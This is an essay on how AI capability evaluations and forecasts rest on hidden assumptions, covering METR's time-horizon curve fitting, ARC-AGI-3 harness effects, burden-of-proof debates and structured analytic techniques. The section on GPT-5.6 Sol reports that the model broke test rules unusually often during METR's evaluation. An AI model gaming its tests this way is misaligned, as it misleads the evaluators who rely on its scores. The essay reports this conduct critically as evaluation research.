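If a system completes 80% of one-hour tasks, a curve through that point with slope β reaches 50% at 4^(1/β) hours, which is 4 hours if β is 1, 5.7 hours if it is 0.8, and 10 hours if it is 0.6. A shallower slope therefore lengthens the horizon of a strong system, which passes most of METR's tasks, but shortens that of a weak one, which fails most of them. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly one month of progress at the fastest rate METR had measured.

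### How doing better can lower the score

More strangely, METR found that better results can lower a model's estimated 50% horizon. It took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure to a success on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

The cause is that the fitting method heavily penalizes a curve when something it rated very unlikely happens. A steep curve predicts that a model this strong will almost never fail a very short task, but language models occasionally do. If a model passes nine of ten easy attempts, that record is about 39 times as probable under a curve that predicts 90% success as under one that predicts 99.9%. A few careless failures can therefore make the whole curve shallower. At the other end, METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve,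 so a shallower curve stays above 50% up to longer task lengths. With the short failures removed, the slope could rise from about 0.6 to about 0.9, and the curve crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, these fits gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. The version that assumed the same slope for all AI systems best predicted results left out of the fit. This is also a strong assumption, but unlike the old penalty, it had passed a test that could have counted against it.

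Other choices mattered as much as the curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of research-engineering tasks, and METR suspects it shows how much a few tasks can move the result.

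Estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of 4. The tasks listed as longest probably rank there partly because their lengths were overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. METR thinks correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but it can't rule out a reduction of 0% or 60%.

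Most of these changes lower the 50% horizons of recent models, so METR's default choices somewhat favored them. The new estimates mostly stay within METR's wide confidence intervals, which already account for chance in the selection of tasks. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty.

### Is a tenfold jump always the same size?

METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, requiring only that longer tasks not be easier on average.

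The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, the time a task takes a person predicts little about how hard it is for AI. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. On METR's graph both jumps look the same, because both multiply the horizon by ten.

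Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend was real by predicting results on groups of related tasks that they had left out of the fit. Both versions of their flexible model beat the straight line on all 12 measures, although for most AI systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The gain was largest for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Horizon estimates for some of these systems moved outside METR's original confidence intervals, while estimates for the strongest systems barely changed.

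Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons match their estimates of general ability almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996), and more closely than the published horizons match the corrected ones. METR's graph may therefore represent the systems' ability at software tasks well but be less accurate about the minutes and hours on its axis. They warn that the straight line may also fail for tasks longer than a day, for which there are no data yet.

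METR runs each system several times on each task, and the simplest analysis also assumes that these runs are independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if they were, a system would get the same result on every run for about 60% of tasks. The actual figure is 83%. For example, METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less evidence than single attempts at six unrelated tasks.

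### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected the model breaking the test's rules more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR scored the attempts that broke the rules in three ways.

| Rule-breaking attempts | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Question the figure answers |
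|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | How long are the tasks it completes half the time within the rules? |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | How well did it do on the attempts where it followed the rules? |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | How long are the tasks on which it gets a passing mark by any means? |

Small differences in success rates can produce gaps this wide. In a hypothetical example, a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks. It follows the rules in six, passing four and failing two, and breaks the rules in the other four. Its success rate is 40% if testers count the rule-breaking attempts as failures, 67% if they exclude them, and 80% if they count them as successes. With a slope of 0.6, those rates imply horizons of about 4, 25 and 81 hours.

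The first row uses METR's standard method. It suits someone who wants to know what work the model will deliver as instructed, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that broke the rules might have succeeded without breaking them. Leaving out the rule-breaking attempts would be fair if the model broke the rules at random, but if it did so mainly on tasks it could not otherwise solve, this discards likely failures and exaggerates its ability. Excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The last figure reflects weaknesses in the tests more than skill at software.

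METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This was a reasonable use of a prior when the instrument had failed. But because METR used the trend to interpret its results, they are not independent evidence that the trend has continued.

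METR had already warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues addresses this by adding tasks that, according to Newsroom America, would take people far longer than the original ones. The new tasks' lengths are estimates, so the problem of overestimated task lengths may return on a larger scale.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. A language model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves, and controls what information it keeps between moves.

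In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The result puzzled OpenAI, which said the same model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI examined the harness rather than concluding that its models were particularly weak at puzzle games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

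OpenAI had a stake in this result, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later found a large effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives scores under two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
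| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes it writes. The best score there, 62.7%, is the one to use when comparing Astra with other models under identical conditions. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories. Its best score, 99.9%, measures how well Astra can play when it has the memory tools its developer built for it.

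If capability means what a system can do under suitable conditions, the higher figure is the better estimate of Astra's capability at these games. It is also arguably the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it provides all the information a player needs and that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. Someone who accepts that requirement can treat the missing 37 points as a real limitation, at least in Astra's ability to decide what to write down. But someone who saw only the Standard results might conclude that Astra needed a lot of reasoning to do well, even though it scored 96.7% under the other harness with the reasoning setting at "none".

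OpenAI's launch announcement used Astra's 99.9% score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own coverage did the same. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Of the 92 points between the published scores, 55 separate the models under the same harness, and the other 37 come from changing the harness.

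## Who has the burden of proof

When both sides can defend their reading of a result, they often argue about which side must prove its reading. A burden of proof is a rule for which side must produce evidence and which view to accept if neither side does. People who invoke one usually call some view "the default", which can mean what to believe without further evidence, who must argue first, or how to act in the meantime.

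A criminal trial separates what people believe, who has to prove the case, and what to do before it is decided. A juror may believe that the defendant is probably guilty. The prosecutor must still make the case, and the juror must acquit if it falls short of the required standard. Before the verdict, a judge may keep the defendant in custody on evidence too weak for a conviction.

### Acting on a 5% chance

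Suppose a company wonders whether its new model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Precautions would cost 1 unit, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cost 50. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, and the precautions work perfectly, they are worth taking when

p × 50 > 1, or p > 2%

If the company thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, the expected loss without precautions is 2.5. The loss from taking them is 1, so the company should take them. It can treat the model as dangerous even though it is 95% sure that it is not.

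The threshold depends on the inputs. It is 4% if the precautions prevent only half the harm, and 20% if they work perfectly but cost 10. If they would make the danger worse, no probability is high enough to justify them. Two people can therefore agree about how likely a danger is and disagree about what to do, or the reverse.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), makes the best-known case for expecting slow change. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades. They argue that better AI methods matter only after companies turn them into products and people reorganise their work around those products. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first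 central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines to benefit from it.

They find similar delays in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They also listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether they will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

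Narayanan and Kapoor say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and they attach no probabilities to it. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call their central claim very weak, and almost a tautology to anyone who shares their picture of how technology affects society. They add that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a breakthrough should change how convincing people find the thesis. This is consistent, because the thesis is about how quickly people put AI to use. But it also means that benchmark scores can hardly count against it, and critics need data on adoption.

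They apply the burden of proof to governments, arguing that a state should not limit freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), they say the bar for a restriction is higher when it responds to harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, falls on people who would not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Their cautionary example is encryption. The US government restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on the technology.

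This is a rule about who must argue before the state acts. Someone could accept it while thinking an AI catastrophe quite likely, or reject it while thinking one very unlikely.

### Whether a speculative risk counts

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They do not consider nuclear war speculative, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

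The AI 2027 group replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, denying that AI risk differs sharply from risks such as nuclear war. A quarter of forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and another quarter put it above 40%, so that probability is a matter of judgment too. The group also recalled early March 2020, when some commentators dismissed a global pandemic because most of the world usually does not change quickly. It accused Narayanan and Kapoor of assuming that people who are uncertain enough should act as if they were certain of safety. It acknowledged that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, had come to nothing.

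The asteroid example supports the group's point about action. Astronomers had time to wait for better measurements because the possible impact was seven years away. The fact that research might show a risk is zero is a reason to do the research, and to wait for the results when a delay would do little harm, but not to set the probability at zero beforehand.

Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is that restrictions might increase the danger. Limiting powerful models to a few companies would leave many products dependent on the same model and its flaws, and fewer outside researchers could study it. In the calculation above, this means doubting that the precaution prevents any harm, and a higher estimate of the risk does not remove that doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help whether or not AI is the source of the threat, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

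In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson defends precaution without relying on exact probabilities. He objects that the rule about controversial beliefs would invalidate a great many existing laws. He recommends "maximin", choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. But the result depends on which worst outcomes people list. Someone whose worst case is a government with sole control of powerful AI could use maximin to oppose licensing.

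The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI is being adopted. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals arranging it. That is fast, but a doctor who asks one question a month counts the same as one who asks before every prescription. The LessWrong essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects more generally that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first and still not be continuous with those of past technologies, but its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right.

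### Who has to explain a plateau

Scott Alexander, who also worked on AI 2027, puts the burden on the other side. In the Astral Codex Ten essay that proposed Lindy's law for AI trends, he wrote that anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level must either offer a model of what will stop it or explain why the law does not apply. He mentions United Nations forecasters who kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters who kept expecting solar power to level off.

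He chose these examples because the forecasts failed. The essay also charts airspeed records, which did level off. He doesn't count how often each kind of forecast comes true.

His demand for a model is reasonable, but his own rule does not always favour continued growth. If AI would take fourteen years to reach the alarming level at the current pace, then under the rule, a seven-year-old trend has only a 33% chance of lasting another fourteen years. In that case, the person who predicts that AI will reach that level has more to explain.

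People who have become confident that AGI is near face a similar demand. A forecaster who once gave AGI within ten years a 5% chance and now gives it 50% has moved from 1:19 odds to even odds. To justify the change, she needs evidence 19 times as probable if AGI is near as if it is not, and others can fairly ask her what that evidence was.

### The most important century

Some people reject forecasts of transformative AI because the consequences sound too extreme. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, suggested that this reaction usually reflects a simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim very improbable. That way of looking at it is a prior, which others can examine once someone states it.

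Karnofsky gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, mainly because of AI. The simplest objection is that there are many centuries and only one can be the most important. The last column of this table gives the likelihood ratio needed to raise each prior to 15%.

| Starting assumption | Prior for this century | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation lasts billions of years, and every century has an equal chance | 1 in 10 million | about 1.8 million |
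| There are 100,000 centuries, each with an equal chance | 1 in 100,000 | about 18,000 |
| Humanity has a 10% chance of starting to settle the galaxy in the next 100 centuries | 1 in 1,000 | about 180 |

Karnofsky defended the last assumption by arguing that if civilisation lasts billions of years, people alive now are among the earliest who will ever live, and civilisation's course is more likely to be set in an early century than in a randomly chosen one. He accepted that this argument alone still left his estimate roughly a hundred times too high. To close the gap, he pointed out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that AI research is less than a century old.

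These facts make the present unusual, but most were also true in 1990. Nobody has a sample of civilisations to show how often such a century turns out to be the decisive one. Karnofsky also took seriously the sceptics' economic argument that the world economy has grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries. It made him especially doubtful of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036.

### What the opposing camps agree on

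In July 2025, members of the AI 2027 and normal-technology camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. In November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, it would not be normal at all, and the normal-technology view would have failed.

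The three AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Both sides thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, perhaps even ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, ten months after the statement, therefore does little to show which side is right. Placing the burden of proof on one side would not settle this either, because both expect similar results for the next few years.

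They did agree on several rules for action. People should treat every current AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give it control of critical systems. Someone who expects strong AGI in 2030 and someone who does not expect it for generations can both follow these rules.

### How much evidence is enough

In philosophy, inductive risk is the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic argument about it. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He concluded that scientists make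 value judgments as part of their work.

Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do with it. For example, the same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to monkeys, and no single standard of proof suits both uses.

Scientists also make judgments while producing the data, which is a problem for Jeffrey's otherwise attractive division of labour. Heather Douglas gives the example of a dioxin study in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Calling every borderline slide a tumour makes dioxin look more dangerous, and that choice affects the count before anyone calculates a probability. METR faced a similar choice when it scored GPT-5.6 Sol's rule-breaking attempts.

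Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to serve as reasons for believing the conclusion. Under this view, an evaluator may ask for stronger proof that a model is harmless because an error could kill people, but she cannot conclude that the model is dangerous on the grounds that this would be the safer thing for people to believe.

### Written defaults for chemicals

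American regulators have long experience with this problem. They may know that a large dose of a chemical causes cancer in rats, but have to set a limit on small doses for people. They rely on stated assumptions, called "default options". Two examples are that what causes cancer in animals can also cause it in humans, and that even the smallest dose carries some risk.

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed this practice in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994). It recommended that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keep its default options, but identify each one it used, give the reasons for it, and state what evidence would justify departing from it. The EPA had already departed from a default in 1991. Some chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats through a protein that people do not make in significant amounts. The agency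 listed the findings needed to show that a chemical acts this way, and agreed not to count the resulting tumours as evidence of a danger to humans.

The council's committee could not agree on how strong the evidence for departing from a default should be, and its report included two opposing papers on the question. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), a later committee recommended keeping a default unless an alternative was clearly superior. It also pointed out that regulators often followed an unwritten default of treating inadequately studied chemicals as if they carried no risk. AI developers make the same assumption if they treat a dangerous ability as absent because nobody has tested for it.

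Default options are partly policy, since regulators choose many of them to protect health when the science is unsettled. In its 1986 cancer guidelines, the EPA warned that its usual method gave a plausible upper limit on risk, and that the true risk might be as low as zero. A newspaper that multiplies such a limit by the population and reports the result as expected deaths is mistaking a cautious upper limit for a prediction.

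### When a precaution becomes a finding

AI developers now default to caution when they are unsure whether a model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons. Anthropic said it had not established that the model was capable enough to require them, but could no longer rule this out. Two months later OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its "High" classification for biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

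On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level on OpenAI's scale for cyber capability. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model.

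In August, OpenAI did not say how likely it thought Astra was to have reached the level. A company could truthfully say "cannot rule out" whether it put the probability at 3% or 60%. The September designation was a claim about the model itself, and outsiders can ask OpenAI for the test results that support it. The designation does not show that everyone who read the August statement as a finding was justified in doing so.

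A precautionary label is still evidence of danger, though often weak evidence. Suppose a developer would give the label to every dangerous model and, because its tests are inconclusive, to 40% of harmless ones. The label then multiplies the odds of danger by 2.5. A reader who started with a 5% probability that the model is dangerous should raise it to about 12%. A headline calling the model dangerous would suggest a much higher probability.

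The error grows when people count precautionary labels. If ten models carry the label and each has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the expected number of dangerous models is one. A forecaster who uses the first label to date when an ability arrived will tend to put it too early, and any trend fitted to such dates will be biased in the same way. Comparisons between companies are skewed too, because a developer that applies the label at a 2% chance of danger will seem to have more dangerous models than one that waits for 50%, even if their models are identical.

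## Finding assumptions and measuring how much rests on them

The EPA could write down its default options because its regulators already knew they relied on them. People who test or forecast AI often rely on assumptions they have never noticed. Suppose a tester asks a model to reconcile two sets of company accounts, and it fails all ten attempts. She concludes, "The model failed, so it cannot do this." Her conclusion takes several things for granted, even though it sounds like a plain report of the result.

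### The reversal question

A quick way to find a hidden assumption is to ask whether you would have accepted the method if the result had gone the other way. The tester imagines that the model passed all ten attempts. If she would then have suspected that the accounts came from a published textbook, or that the grading was too lenient, she already had a view of what the model could do and was looking for faults only in results that contradicted it.

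In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested ways to reduce bias in students with strong views about the death penalty. The students read about studies with opposite findings and tended to find the one that supported their own side more convincing. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help, but telling them to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed the bias.

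Holding passes and failures to different standards can be justified. For example, a tester who knows the answers have leaked should trust a pass less than a failure. The reversal question reveals the difference in standards, which she then has to justify.

### The Key Assumptions Check

Intelligence analysts have a more methodical procedure, the Key Assumptions Check. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce) describes it as a systematic attempt to state and question the assumptions that shape how an analyst interprets evidence. In the version summarised in *Key Assumptions Check*, which is based on a textbook by Beebe and Pherson, a group that includes outsiders lists the assumptions, criticises them, and sorts them into supported, uncertain and unsupported.

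Another guide with the same title, *Key Assumptions Check*, applies the procedure to the sniper who attacked people around Washington in 2002. The prevailing theory was that he was a white man with military training who drove a white van. A witness had credibly reported the van, but more than 70,000 white vans were registered in the Washington suburbs. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet. He had served in the army, however, so the check would have cast doubt on a correct assumption along with the wrong ones, because it identifies beliefs that lack support, whether or not they are true.

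The tester's list might look like this:

| Assumption | Status | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts can be reconciled | Supported | An accountant has already done it |
| The grading script accepts every correct answer | Uncertain | Grade the ten answers by hand |
| The model could read both files | Uncertain | Look at the record of its actions |
| Other instructions would give the same result | Unsupported | Reword them and run the test again |
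| Ten failures mean that it never succeeds | Unsupported | Run more attempts |

The last assumption is weak even if the test has no faults, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of failing ten independent attempts in a row.

### Trials of structured techniques

The Key Assumptions Check is one of many "structured analytic techniques", which American intelligence agencies adopted widely after they misjudged Iraq's weapons programs. Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence that particular techniques correct the errors they target. In their own small review, intelligence reports that used such techniques considered a wider range of outcomes than other reports. The analysts who used the techniques may simply have been more thorough or had more time, since the review was not an experiment.

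Much of the experimental work concerns a different technique, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An analyst lists hypotheses and evidence in a table, marks where they are inconsistent, and favours the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that ACH gives no guidance on how to revise prior beliefs and disregards supporting evidence. If one hypothesis has a prior probability of 95% and its rival 5%, a single piece of weak evidence against only the first makes ACH favour the rival, although Bayes' rule would still strongly favour the first.

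*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier trials and reports new ones. The table combines these trials with older studies that Artner and colleagues list. Confirmation bias here means giving too much weight to evidence that supports a favoured hypothesis.

| Technique and participants | Result |
|---|---|
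| ACH, 50 intelligence analysts | No gain in accuracy, and less consistent reasoning |
| ACH, 191 law students | No difference from students who had only read about bias |
| ACH's table layout, 161 university students and staff | No less confirmation bias, though a table with hypotheses down the side did reduce it |
| ACH, professionals and non-professionals | Less confirmation bias, but only among people without an intelligence background |
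| Structured hypothesis testing, military analysts | Much better accuracy in one experiment, little effect in another |
| Writing scenarios, two experiments | Less accurate predictions |

In the trial, 50 analysts gave probabilities for four hypotheses, exactly one of which had to be true, so each analyst's probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to 154% on average in the control group and 177% in the ACH group, a difference that could be due to chance. Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 100% cut the average error by about a third.

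Dhami and colleagues also found that most of the 62 Dutch military analysts they tested showed no confirmation bias, so some techniques may be meant to correct a bias that their users don't have. Artner and colleagues cite studies in which appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view the advocate was supposed to challenge.

Training has done better in some trials. In an experiment with most of one European country's national risk analysts, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues found that a single training session reduced confirmation bias (*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*). In another experiment, 290 graduate students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Those who had already taken a similar session were 19% less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed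 the initial hypothesis.

None of these trials tested the Key Assumptions Check. It seems sensible, takes little effort, and produces a list that other people can criticise, but the belief that it improves judgment is close to a non-empirical prior.

### What an Evaluation Card records

Jo and Wilson designed their Evaluation Card for AI tests in particular. It has four parts:

1. What a higher score is supposed to mean.
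2. Whether the tasks have a structure, such as several skills that each question requires.
3. Which sources of variation, such as wording or settings, the evaluator averages over and which she holds fixed.
4. Whether the conclusions survive under other plausible theories of capability.

To show why these choices matter, the researchers gave seven small open models eight kinds of task and analysed the answers under four theories. The simplest theory treats ability as average accuracy, while another gives hard questions more weight. Under the second of these, one model's estimated ability was lower for spotting sarcasm than for picking out words that belong to a category, even though it was equally accurate at both, because the sarcasm questions were easier.

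The other two theories estimate separate skills from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The models did badly at recommending films. Under one theory, only a lack of social reasoning could explain this, while the other also allowed for a lack of knowledge about the world. The second theory gave the models markedly higher scores for social reasoning from the same answers. A tester who says that a model "cannot do this" therefore has to specify which skill it lacks.

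Jo and Wilson also tested 20 rewordings of each question. Rewording changed average accuracy on a task by up to 15 percentage points, and whether accuracy rose or fell depended on the model and the task. In a preliminary test with the stronger GPT-4.1 models, the shifts were generally smaller, from about 0 to 8 points on film recommendations. On questions about causation, two small models beat larger ones from the same families under the original wording, but the larger models did better when results were averaged over the rewordings.

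They remark that the new order matches what they would have expected from the models' sizes. The reversal question applies here too, because a reader who trusts size might have suspected the rewordings if they had put the smaller models ahead. Averaging over many wordings is still better, because one wording may happen to suit one model, and that reason holds whichever model wins.

For the accounts test, the third part of the card would show that the tester used the same instructions and settings throughout. Her conclusion would then read, "With these instructions and settings, the model did not reconcile these accounts in ten attempts."

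### Auditing a test against its claim

In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) starts with the ability a test is supposed to measure and works towards the test. He argues that researchers who optimise for a benchmark gradually come to define the ability as whatever the benchmark rewards, and then can no longer see what the benchmark misses. Testers can apply the four steps of his audit to their own conclusions.

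| Step | For the accounts test |
|---|---|
| State the claimed ability | Find and explain every mismatch between two unfamiliar ledgers |
| Extract the assumptions about what it requires | Matching entries whose dates or descriptions differ |
| Derive what the system and its surroundings must provide | Access to both complete ledgers and a way to keep notes |
| Ask whether the test separates systems with the ability from systems without it | If the software cuts off the second ledger halfway, both kinds fail |

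If the software did cut off the ledger, ten failures would be no evidence that the model lacks the ability. The same audit would also show whether a model could pass without the ability. For example, if the two ledgers always differed in exactly one entry, a program could pass by comparing them line by line, even if it couldn't match entries that someone had recorded differently.

Kalaitzidis audits a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI that learns autonomously. They suggest comparing how many trials a system and a person need to learn a new task, and measuring how many hours of exposure the system needs to learn language as well as a child does. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well on both without learning from live feedback, which he thinks their claim requires. He would interrupt the feedback and test whether learning suffers.

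That is a useful experiment, but the verdict depends on what counts as learning. Kalaitzidis takes the requirement for live feedback from cybernetics, one of several traditions the proposal invokes. Someone who defines learning by its results could accept the original tests and call the feedback requirement mechanistic chauvinism. Kalaitzidis acknowledges that the audit needs a claim about mechanism as well as behaviour, and that its output still has to be tested. He says researchers should reject the method if its criteria predict behaviour in new conditions no better than ordinary benchmarks do, but he does not run that comparison in the paper.

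### Varying the priors

These methods can produce a long list of assumptions, many of which hardly matter. *Assumption Surfacing*, a guide to a related technique, recommends setting aside an assumption if its opposite would lead to much the same choice, then rating the rest by impact and plausibility. Sensitivity analysis measures impact by varying an input over a range of reasonable values and recording how much the conclusion changes, as Davidson did with his first-trial probabilities.

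For the accounts test, let p be the tester's prior that the model has the ability. Let q be the probability that a model with the ability would fail all ten attempts anyway, through bad luck or a faulty test. If a model without the ability always fails, then

P(able | ten failures) = pq / (pq + 1 − p)

| Prior that the model is able | q = 5% | q = 20% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 5% | 11% |
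| 50% | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% | 44% | 67% |

The model probably lacks the ability in eight of the table's nine cases, so that conclusion is fairly secure within this range, but the stronger claim that it almost certainly lacks the ability is not. The tester can estimate q by running the same test on models that have reconciled other accounts successfully. If those models almost never fail all ten attempts, the first column applies, and even someone who began 80% confident that the model had the ability should now think it probably doesn't.

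Analysts often vary one input at a time, which can miss important combinations. If the tester starts from the middle of the table, changing only the prior never raises the probability above 44%, and changing only q never raises it above 33%. The probability passes 50% only when the prior and q are both high.

She also chose the range. A reader who started at 95% would end at about 90% if q were 50%, and the table doesn't show whether 95% is a reasonable starting point. The range can also be wide for one assumption and too narrow for a more important one. Cotra's forecast covered very different biological anchors but relied on one main source for algorithmic progress, where she made her most consequential mistake.

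### Running every defensible analysis

Choices about data and methods can matter as much as priors. In a 2018 study, 29 teams of researchers used the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Each team made defensible decisions about which statistical model to use and what to adjust for.

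In a multiverse analysis, one team runs all the reasonable combinations of analysis choices and reports every result. Sara Steegen and her colleagues gave the method this name in 2016. METR did something similar on a small scale when it tried about a dozen ways of fitting its success curve.

For example, a forecast of when AI will be able to handle long projects can start from METR's estimate of a 320-minute time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

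| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Time to the first doubling | 89, 131 or 196 days |
| Later doublings | Each takes 10% less time than the last, the same time, or 10% more |
| What counts as a long project | One working month or one working year |

The 18 combinations give dates from November 2026 to August 2032. Switching from the shortest doubling time to the longest always makes the wait 2.2 times as long. Switching from accelerating to slowing growth makes it 1.5 times as long for a one-month project, but 2.1 times as long for a one-year project. For forecasting one-month projects, measuring the current doubling time is therefore more useful than learning whether growth will accelerate or slow. The reverse is true for much longer projects.

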